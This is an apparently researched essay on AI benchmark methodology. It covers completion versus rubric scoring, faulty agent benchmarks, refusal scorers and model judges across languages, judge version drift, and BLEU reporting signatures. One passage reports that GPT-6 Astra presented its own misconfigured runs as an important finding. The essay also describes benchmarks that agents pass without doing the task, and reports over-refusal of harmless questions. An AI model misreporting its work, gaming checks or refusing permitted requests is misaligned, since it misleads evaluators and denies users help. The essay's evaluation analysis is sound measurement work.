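According to Orlanski, who has published results on the benchmark, the middle rate counts a checkpoint even if the agent failed earlier ones. The strict rate presumably counts it only if the agent passed those too. The leads are only four, one and six checkpoints, which is too little evidence to call any of these systems the best coder. The drop in scores from left to right, as the measures get harder, is much clearer. Every system loses more than 50 points between the core tests and the strict rate.

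### How a 65% average can include no finished tasks

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported six models' results on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but no model completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Both statements hold because the 65% is an average over the items marked, while the zero is the number of tasks on which a model met the full standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the marking in an earlier round of the test, in October. The score is the share of items met on a rubric that lists what Epoch would judge a human employee on. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

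The formula for long answers gives a rough idea of how far apart those numbers can be. If a task had 20 independent items and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. With an 82% chance, it would do so about once in 53. These figures are only illustrative, because real rubric items vary in difficulty and are rarely independent, but they show why even a 17-point lead might not produce one finished task.

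The missing items can also be the ones that matter most. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone would have to notice the mistake before using any of the work. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the job, since the models may have met mostly the easier items.

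Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks in five areas, with one attempt per task and no human help. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that round and also averaged 65%, so different versions of Astra had the same average in the two rounds.

The count of zero depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That makes sense for finding out what models still can't do. But an evaluator who drops tasks as models master them will keep finding that models complete almost none of the remaining tasks, and readers need to know about the dropped tasks to interpret that result.

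### Agents that pass without doing the work

All-or-nothing marking depends heavily on the check that decides whether an agent has finished. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular AI agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A benchmark has outcome validity if an agent passes the check if and only if it has completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

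| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Empty replies passed impossible tasks | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent could pass without resolving a task | Scores of up to 100% for no work |
| KernelBench | Random tests missed faulty code | Scores 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Faulty string matching | Scores 5.2% too high |

Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A good agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned nothing also left the booking unchanged, so it passed these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

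KernelBench's fault was in its fuzz testing, which runs a program on automatically generated inputs and compares its output with that of a correct program. The inputs have to be able to expose mistakes. For example, if a function is supposed to turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, a program that always returns zero will pass any test that uses only negative numbers.

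Small marking errors can still change a ranking when the top scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, without a correct repair. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

For substring matching, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes checks on whether the scorer handles words such as "not" and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. For a model judge, it requires evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. When its developers applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

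Zhu and colleagues use a form of partial credit, giving a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies. This helps a developer who has a list of things to fix, but it is less useful for choosing a benchmark, because a single fault like SWE-Lancer's can make a result worthless no matter how many other items the benchmark satisfies.

### CORE-Bench: from 78% to 95% by hand

Automatic marking can also reject good work. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must run the code and answer questions about the results. A Princeton team tests agents on it for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In December 2025 the team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, up from the 42% it had published a week earlier.

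Most of that rise came from a change of scaffold, not from marking. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Anthropic's Claude Code, which raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the benchmark added the remaining 17 points.

To allow for rounding and random variation, the team had run each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. The usual formula for such an interval, with mean $\bar{x}$, standard deviation $d$ and $n$ runs, is

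$$\bar{x} \pm t \, d \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With three runs, $t$ is about 4.3, so the interval extends about five standard deviations each way. But if all three runs give the same result, $d$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent whose computer rounded the last decimal place differently would then fail. Other tasks had more than one valid reading, but the scorer accepted only one.

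The team checked the answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It also removed a ninth task because the original paper's dataset was no longer online. HAL's *Claude Code* page lists the automatic score as 77.78%, which matches 35 of 45 tasks. With two failures in the remaining 44 tasks, the new score is 95.5%. That is 42 correct answers, only seven more than before, so the eight corrections don't quite match the totals. Removing the ninth task can explain only about two points of the rise, and the rest must come from the manual corrections.

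When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough to expose these faults. Later agents solved tasks in correct ways that the team hadn't expected. All-or-nothing marking magnifies the effect of grading errors. If a task has 20 checks and each independently rejects good work 1% of the time, a perfect agent would average 99% with partial credit but pass only 82% of tasks.

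Hand-marking biases scores upward if people review mainly failures, because correcting a failure can only raise the score. Such a review would have missed the empty replies in τ-bench, which had been marked as passes. Comparisons are also unfair if only one system's results are reviewed by hand. A report should label a hand-corrected 95% as such when listing it beside another agent's automatic score.

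### Matching the marking to the question

Partial credit is usually better for tracking progress, because a completion rate can stay at zero while models improve. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026, and the models failed every task. In the November round, models also completed no task to an employee's standard, so the count of finished tasks couldn't show whether anything had changed between the rounds.

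Completion rates track progress once models start finishing tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects on which an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the index's release in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

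Whether unfinished work is useful depends on how long it takes to finish. If the time is proportional to the missing marks, system A in the ten-task example leaves four tasks' worth of work and system B leaves six. If a person has to start again whenever the result is imperfect, A leaves ten and B still leaves six. A rubric average can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator should measure the repair time directly, including the time spent finding the mistakes.

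For a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer system, the main result should be how often the model finishes, since an attack that lacks a necessary step doesn't work. The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability $c$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - c)^k$$

A 20-step attack with an 80% chance of success at each step works only 1.2% of the time, but an attacker who can try 100 times has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Marks for each step are still worth recording, because a skilled person might complete a step that the model can't. They can also show how close a later model may be to completing the attack alone, since raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% would make the same attack work about ten times as often.

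## Refusals counted by keywords and by model judges

The benchmarks described so far score a model on whether it does what someone asked. Safety tests also count how often a model refuses. Developers generally want a high refusal rate on dangerous requests and a low one on harmless ones, and in both cases a scorer has to decide which replies are refusals.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Its keyword scorer puts each reply in lower case and counts it as a refusal if it begins with any of 21 phrases, including "sorry", "I cannot", "it's not ethical" and "as an AI".

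### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks four models, "How do I shoot a good portrait?" The table compares how the keyword scorer marks their replies with how a careful person would mark them under two published definitions of refusal.

| Invented reply | Keywords | Person, XSTest definition | Person, SORRY-Bench definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help you shoot anyone." | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
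| "Let's talk about something more peaceful." | Answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I'm sorry your last photos were blurry. Turn your friend towards a window and focus on the eyes." | Refusal | Answer | Answer |
| "Sure! To shoot a good portrait, take a portrait that is good." | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The second definition comes from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test with 440 unsafe instructions. It counts a reply as a refusal unless the reply has substantial content that helps with the request. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however poor. Each definition suits its purpose, because an empty reply to a dangerous request does no harm, and even a bad answer to a harmless question shows that the model tried to answer.

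The definitions also differ on replies that refuse and then help anyway. XSTest calls these partial refusals, and SORRY-Bench calls them fulfilment.

Under the XSTest definition, the keyword scorer gets the right refusal rate even though it misclassifies the second and third replies. If $r$ is the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the scorer catches and $f$ the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, then

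$$\text{measured rate} = r s + (1 - r) f$$

Here all three are 0.5, so the missed refusal and the false alarm cancel out. A model judge's errors can cancel out too. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals from abstentions, where a model declines to commit to an answer, for example because it doesn't know. Its judge found abstentions in 44% of a sample and people found them in 46%, but they disagreed on 11% of the replies. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that a scorer works, and the errors may not cancel out on the next model.

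### XSTest's three sets of marks

Röttger and colleagues labeled the same replies by hand, by keywords, and with GPT-4 as a judge. The table combines full and partial refusals.

| Model | Harmless: people (%) | Harmless: keywords (%) | Harmless: judge (%) | Unsafe: people (%) | Unsafe: keywords (%) | Unsafe: judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 | 100 | 98 | 85 |
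| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 | 100 | 95.5 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 36 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 96.5 | 67 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 99.5 | 96 | 88 |

On harmless questions, all three methods ranked the five models in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between models are less reliable. Keyword counting lowered Llama 2's measured refusal rate by 11 points and raised GPT-4's by five, partly because it counted replies like one that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" and then answered the question as refusals.

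Röttger and colleagues say that both automatic methods preserve the ranking of the models, but this isn't quite true for the unsafe questions. As judge, GPT-4 gave its own replies the highest refusal rate, while people rated both versions of Llama 2 half a point higher than GPT-4. The bigger problem is that the judge missed refusals. In one set where people marked every reply as a refusal, it marked only 73%. GPT-4 also refused to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful replies, and Röttger and colleagues counted those replies as compliance.

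### How closely scorers agree with people

If 95 of 100 replies are refusals, a scorer that calls everything a refusal agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the two sets of labels match, and $p_e$ is the share expected to match by chance. The scorer that labels every reply a refusal gets a kappa of 0. If half the replies are refusals and a scorer matches the human labels on 90% of all replies, kappa is 0.8.

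Six of the SORRY-Bench researchers labelled 7,040 replies and used 4,400 of the labels to test scorers. Several other papers ran smaller checks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared labels from keyword matching and from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, with those of three annotators on replies to XSTest questions. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studied whether models help people get round unjust rules, and sorted replies into helping, deflecting and refusing. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used a majority vote of three classifiers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used a model judge to classify both refusals and the reasons given for them.

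| Source | Replies in the check | Scorer | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 4,400 | Keywords | – | 0.37 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,400 | WildGuard | – | 0.61 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,400 | GPT-4o | – | 0.79 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,400 | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | – | 0.81 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | XSTest replies | Keywords | 90.0 | 0.80 |
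| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | XSTest replies | WildGuard | 96.3 | 0.93 |
| *Blind Refusal* | 200 | Model judge, against each of two people | – | 0.89, 0.93 |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 50 | Vote of three classifiers | 90.0 | 0.80 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 100 | Model judge | 95.0 | 0.86 |
| *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* | 200 | Refusal labels | 95 | 0.90 |

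Model judges beat keywords in both direct comparisons, but the kappa for keywords is 0.37 in one and 0.80 in the other, and WildGuard's also varies widely. The 2026 comparison left out replies that annotators disagreed on, which removes many hard cases. SORRY-Bench includes replies to reworded and translated instructions, and counts nonsensical replies as refusals. A kappa measured on one set of replies, under one definition of refusal, may not hold for another set or definition.

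The fine-tuned judge had an advantage too, because Xie and colleagues trained it on 2,640 of their own labels for replies to the same 440 instructions. Those labels were examples of how they applied their definition.

A judge that recognises refusals well can be much worse at subtler questions. In *Blind Refusal*, kappa fell to between 0.50 and 0.59 when the judge had to decide whether a reply engaged with the reasons for breaking the rule or whether helping would cause harm.

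A keyword list can almost never raise a false alarm and still miss most refusals, if the model declines in words that aren't on the list. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) used a list with terms such as "undefined" and "no solution" to check whether models reject unanswerable questions. A model-assisted review of 4,500 records found only four false alarms. But when Röttger and colleagues scored Mistral 7B's replies to the 200 unsafe questions, keywords flagged 15 as refusals and people found 72 full or partial refusals, so the keywords missed at least 57. The results are compatible because the first concerns $f$ and the second concerns $s$.

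### Ten languages and one judge

In early 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, tested whether model judges work outside English. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the lead countries. Vij, Chua and colleagues give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

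Singapore's institute ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on prompts in ten languages, and a third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the participating institutes then labelled the replies.

| Language of the prompts | Judge and people disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5 or less |
| Korean | 6.7 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
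| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Japanese | 18.9 |

Vij and colleagues don't specify whether these figures refer to acceptability or refusal, but the French and Japanese results suggest they refer to refusal. The French team found 97% agreement on acceptability and 8% disagreement on refusals in two of the three datasets. The judge and people disagreed about refusal in 19.9% of the 800 Japanese replies with a full breakdown, and about acceptability in 7.4%.

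In the Japanese breakdown, the judge undercounted refusals for both models. For one model, the judge found 67 refusals in 400 replies and people found 152, so the refusal rate was 17% by the judge's count and 38% by people's. For the other model, the judge found 150 and people found 224. People agreed with every refusal the judge flagged, so all the refusal errors were misses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, by contrast, all five errors were false alarms.

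One cause may be where the refusal appears in the reply. The Farsi annotator found that the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start, and Farsi replies often explained first and declined later. Japanese, Korean and French replies also tended to avoid a blunt "no". A keyword scorer that checks only the opening words has much the same weakness. In Kiswahili, the judge generally flagged more refusals than people did, but it missed a reply that began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't".

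The human labels had problems of their own, so the disagreement rates aren't error rates for the judge. Japan's team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. One person labelled all the Telugu replies, and Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw a reply again. The teams also seem to have applied the definition of a refusal differently. French annotators counted as refusals some replies that gave a warning and harmless general information, while the Mandarin team counted as non-refusals some replies that called an activity illegal and suggested legal methods.

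The language labels don't always match the language of the responses. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so the Telugu figure partly measures how well the judge reads English.

In a follow-up exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes used two judges and translated the judges' instructions to see whether the translation changed their reasoning.

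### What to record about a judge

Vij and colleagues don't name their judge model, so nobody else can reproduce its verdicts. A judge's provenance has at least five parts, and each can change a refusal rate or how much readers should trust that rate.

| Part | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Model version | On SORRY-Bench, kappa was 0.53 for GPT-3.5 and 0.79 for GPT-4o |
| Prompt | Asking Llama 3 70B to reason first cut its kappa from 0.72 to 0.32 |
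| Rubric | The fourth portrait reply is an answer under one definition and a refusal under the other |
| Threshold | Counting partial refusals raises Llama 2's rate on harmless questions from 38% to 59.6% |
| Human check | Annotators who can see the judge's verdicts may copy them |

The threshold is the rule that turns the judge's output into a final mark. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, two votes out of three were enough to count as a refusal. Requiring all three would have removed three of the five false alarms, which were 2–1 votes, but it might also have missed some real refusals. The individual votes are worth saving too, because they can show when one judge decides most of the results, as one strict member of OpenTWBench's panel did in almost every case.

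Evaluators should also record how they scored cases where the judge itself refused. Röttger and colleagues counted these as compliance by the tested model, whereas Xie and colleagues counted them as disagreements between the judge and people. Under Xie and colleagues' rule, one small Llama judge got a kappa of −0.51.

Readers need to know the human check's sample size, its agreement figures and whether the annotators worked blind. A 90% agreement rate on 50 replies, as in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. The annotators in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* could not see the model's identity or the automatic verdict, which makes that paper's figures more convincing than those from the Japanese exercise.

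### When the provider updates the judge

Suppose a regulator tracks a model that always refuses 40% of a fixed set of requests. The first judge catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of other replies, so it reports 39%. The provider then replaces it with a version that catches 70% and flags 2%:

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.292$$

The chart now shows a fall of almost ten points, although the tested model hasn't changed. The regulator might not know about the replacement, because some providers use one name for whichever version is current.

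The best evidence on judge updates comes from tasks other than counting refusals. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Every version change shifted the average severity, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One judge never scored the English essays because its provider withdrew it partway through the study.

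*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three updates to open models that scored research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed.

Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the old scores if a new judge is only stricter or more lenient, re-scoring the old items if it ranks them differently, and not using the new judge if it can no longer tell items apart. Their results don't show whether a refusal judge that gives yes-or-no marks is more or less stable than one that grades essays.

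An evaluator can detect a change in scoring by having the old and new judges mark the same stored replies. Sunkavalli caught four of the five shifts with 20 essays, and Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 calls to the judges. Refusals probably need the larger number, since changing one yes-or-no mark out of 20 moves the refusal rate by five percentage points. A change to the judge's prompt needs the same test, and *Who Drifted* (2026) treats a new model version and a stricter scoring prompt as separate sources of drift. If the old judge is still available, running both on the same replies also links the scores from before and after the change.

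### The case for keywords

A keyword list avoids this problem because no provider can update it. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same reply the same score, and anyone can see which phrase made a reply count as a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) chose keywords for XSTest partly because others can reproduce the results more easily than those of a commercial judge. It also cites a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues in which three annotators' labels closely matched the keyword scores on XSTest.

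Keyword matching is therefore reasonable for repeated tests of one model whose refusals follow a familiar pattern. It is poorly suited to comparing models that phrase refusals differently, because it will probably miss more refusals from some models than from others. On XSTest's unsafe questions, keyword matching lowered Mistral 7B's measured refusal rate by 28.5 points but GPT-4's by only 3.5.

A judge with downloadable weights is often a better compromise. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral judge scores all of SORRY-Bench in about 11 seconds, while GPT-4o takes 260, and it agrees with people slightly more often than GPT-4o does. Anyone can keep a copy. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) still used it two years later to find the refusals among replies from 32 models.

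Refusal rates from the same scorer can stop being comparable over time if the tested models change how they refuse. In 2023, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." If a later version declined just as often but opened with an explanation, a keyword scorer would count far fewer refusals. Evaluators therefore need to check a sample of replies by hand whenever the tested model changes.

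## BLEU: a score that carries its settings

No provider can change a fixed scorer such as a keyword list, but its scores still can't be compared if researchers run it with different settings and don't report them. Machine translation researchers had this problem with a formula called BLEU. In 2018 one of them released a program that prints the settings with every score.

### How BLEU works

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human's. Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive, as *TensorBLEU* (2025) recounts. The scorer splits both translations into tokens, here mostly words and punctuation marks. It then counts how many of the machine's sequences of one, two, three and four tokens also appear in the human reference. If $p_n$ is the share of sequences of length $n$ that match,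 $c$ is the length of the machine's translation and $r$ is the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1 - r/c}\right)$$

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by translating only the easy words. A word also counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't raise the score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

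Suppose the reference is "The boat left the harbour at dawn." and the machine translation is "The boat left the port at dawn." If the scorer splits only at spaces, "dawn." is one token, but many scorers make the full stop a separate token.

| Sequence length | Matches, split at spaces | Matches, full stop separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
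| 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| BLEU | 48.9 | 50.0 |

The translation is the same in both columns, but the score rises by 1.1 points. The effect can be much larger on unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scored output in glosses, which are written labels for signs. The output scored 25.61 with tokenisation and 10.18 without, because splitting the labels created many trivial matches.

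### Why published scores could not be compared

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how text preparation affects the BLEU scores of a real system from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Post prepared the system's translations and the references in several common ways and calculated BLEU for each, in 12 language directions. Four of these directions show the pattern.

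| Direction | Researcher's own tokeniser | The same, with compounds split | WMT's built-in tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 |
| English to Turkish | 18.5 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| English to Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| English to Czech | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 |

The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about one point over the 12 directions and reached 1.8 for German to English. Many papers reported improvements smaller than that. WMT's tokeniser raised some scores and lowered others, so readers can't convert one kind of score to the other by adding a constant. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points to the German-to-English score of 33.0.

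Some mistakes in preparing the reference inflate the score. Older translation systems often replaced rare words with a placeholder. If a researcher accidentally does the same to the reference, the placeholders in the two texts count as matches. In Post's test, this raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post reports making a milder version of this error in an early workflow, which altered the reference and moved scores by half a point.

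The number of references also affects the BLEU score, since a second human translation gives the machine translation more wordings to match. The same English-to-Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

Post then tried to identify the settings used in seven well-cited papers and couldn't for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even the name of the test set could be ambiguous. WMT's 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers didn't know this.

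Researchers who build parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences, had avoided most of this trouble. They all used one scoring program, with a file that specified how to handle awkward cases, such as whether punctuation counts. Post credits that program with almost thirty years of comparable results and proposes something similar for translation.

### A line printed with the score

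Post's program, SacreBLEU, takes ordinary text and applies its own tokeniser. It also downloads the standard test sets, so researchers don't have to handle the references. It prints a short line called a signature with each score. In the documentation's example, an English-to-German system scores 20.8, and the signature has six fields separated by vertical bars, starting with `nrefs:1|case:mixed`.

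| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | Each sentence has one human reference |
| case:mixed | Capital letters count |
| eff:no | All four sequence lengths count, even one with no matches |
| tok:13a | The tokeniser follows WMT's standard script |
| smooth:exp | A sequence length with no matches gets a small value instead of zero |
| version:2.0.0 | The release of SacreBLEU |

The program also prints the four match rates (54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%) and a brevity penalty of 1. The geometric mean of the match rates is 20.8, which a reader can check by hand.

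Reporting the signature takes an author almost no effort, because the program already has every setting when it calculates the score and the author only has to copy one line. Describing the same settings in prose takes more space and effort, and Post found that even meticulous researchers struggled to include that much detail. People who fill in a record by hand also leave things out. The cybersecurity team's example card, for instance, omitted the name of the model judge.

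A signature covers only what happens inside the program, so it doesn't record changes made to the text beforehand. It can also record a bad setting without flagging it. In another of SacreBLEU's examples, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser, 13a, and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. The `tok` field would differ, but only a reader who knew that 13a doesn't suit Japanese would see the problem.

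The signature has also lost some information since 2018. Post's original example had fields for the language pair and the test set, including the version of the 2014 English–German set. The current example has neither field, although the user had to specify both the language pair and the test set to run it. Two papers can therefore report identical signatures for scores on different tests.

Nor does any field name the averaging method. SacreBLEU normally pools the matches from all sentences before dividing, but a researcher can instead score each sentence and average the results. With $m_i$ matches among $w_i$ sequences in sentence $i$, and $n$ sentences, a simplified version of the two methods is

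$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

Pooling gives long sentences more weight, much as MMLU's micro average gives large subjects more weight. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) applied both methods to 492 sets of system outputs. The average BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with pooling and 0.39 with sentence averages.

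### Whether researchers used it

*TensorBLEU* calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores, but translation researchers were slow to adopt it. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020, and 98.8% of them used BLEU. Use of SacreBLEU grew after 2018 but was still far from general in 2020, even though Marie and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned the program. Authors who used it often left out the signature, and some compared its scores with scores from other tools.

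Meanwhile, more researchers were copying rivals' scores from earlier papers instead of running the rival systems. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 did it. Copying saves time and is harmless if both scores were computed the same way, but readers often couldn't tell whether they were.

To show the risk, Marie and colleagues took one Japanese-to-English system and processed its output and the references in ways common in the field. Its score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8. The system was 1.1 points behind the leader in that year's competition, so anyone who copied the leader's score and compared it with the 27.8 would have wrongly ranked this system above the leader.

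Of the papers from 2019 and 2020, 38 (17.4%) combined every bad practice the review looked for. They relied on BLEU alone, compared copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems trained or tested on different data. A signature would have helped with only some of these problems. Marie and colleagues call SacreBLEU a patch and recommend that authors stop comparing copied scores.

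Warnings had even less effect. Since October 2017, a popular older scoring script had displayed a message that its scores depend on the user's tokeniser and are unlikely to be reproducible, but researchers often kept publishing its scores.

Later figures are better. Cavalin and colleagues examined 345 translation papers from two major conferences between 2020 and 2023. Of the 341 that used BLEU, 183 (54%) referred to SacreBLEU, and 122 gave no clear indication of how they had calculated the score. At most 54% printed a signature, because the count included any paper that referred to the program. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) still prints full signatures for BLEU and for chrF++, a related score that also compares sequences of characters.

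### BLEU and ROUGE outside translation

ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores for summaries, has no widely used standard signature. If having a signature were enough to improve reporting, papers that use BLEU should describe their scoring better than papers that use ROUGE.

*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviews 110 papers from 2023 on summarisation, dialogue and other kinds of text generation. Of these, 63.6% of the papers using BLEU and 62.6% of those using ROUGE gave no implementation details. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that scores from different implementations may be incompatible, citing both Post and a study of ROUGE, Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023).

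In this field, five years after SacreBLEU's release, BLEU papers gave no more detail than ROUGE papers did. The figures are approximate, because the reviewers often disagreed in an early trial of their categories. A likely explanation is that translation researchers made a habit of reporting the signature, but the habit didn't spread with the metric. Other fields that borrowed BLEU show the same gap. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of tools that write comments on program code, found few details about BLEU in the papers. The survey could recover most of them from the code and data released with the papers, but this took more work than reading a signature.

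### Signatures for scorers that are models

Translation researchers have since moved towards COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that COMET also has hidden settings. They scored the same translations with the same trained network under two versions of the COMET software. Switching from the newer version to the older one lowered one system's English-to-German score from 0.837 to 0.796 and raised its English-to-Chinese score from 0.862 to 0.911.

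The precision of the computer's arithmetic can also affect COMET scores. Halving it from 32 bits to 16 made no meaningful difference. Cutting it to 8 bits raised the average English-to-German score from 0.822 to 0.852 but made the scores much less useful, because the share of system pairs that COMET put in the same order as human raters fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers that reported COMET scores and found that 50 didn't name the version of the network. The team released sacreCOMET, a tool that prints the versions of Python and COMET, the precision and the name of the network. The name identifies exactly one scorer because anyone can download the network and the file stays the same.

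A general language model used as a judge is harder to identify in one line, because its prompt and rubric may run to pages and the provider may update the model. The line could contain a hash, a short code computed from the prompt's text. Readers could then tell whether two evaluators used the same prompt, but they would still need the prompt itself to know what the judge had to decide.

Even complete settings don't guarantee that a model will repeat its output. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) proposes scoring sign-language translation with questions that a language model writes about the text. On one benchmark, BLEU was identical to the last bit in all ten repeats of the test. The model wrote the same questions in only 57.6% of calls on one benchmark and 62.8% on another, partly because the designers had it sample at random for more variety. The paper concludes that evaluators can compare systems without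 the exact questions, but need them to reproduce results for individual items.

### What language-model harnesses provide

The LM Evaluation Harness reports something fairly close to a signature. Next to each score, its results table gives the task's version, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the names of the metric and the filter that processes replies. These names can be much less informative than SacreBLEU's fields. For example, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists a filter called "exact match" for a maths test. The filter runs a custom function, `extract_all_responses`, and neither name shows how the function finds an answer.

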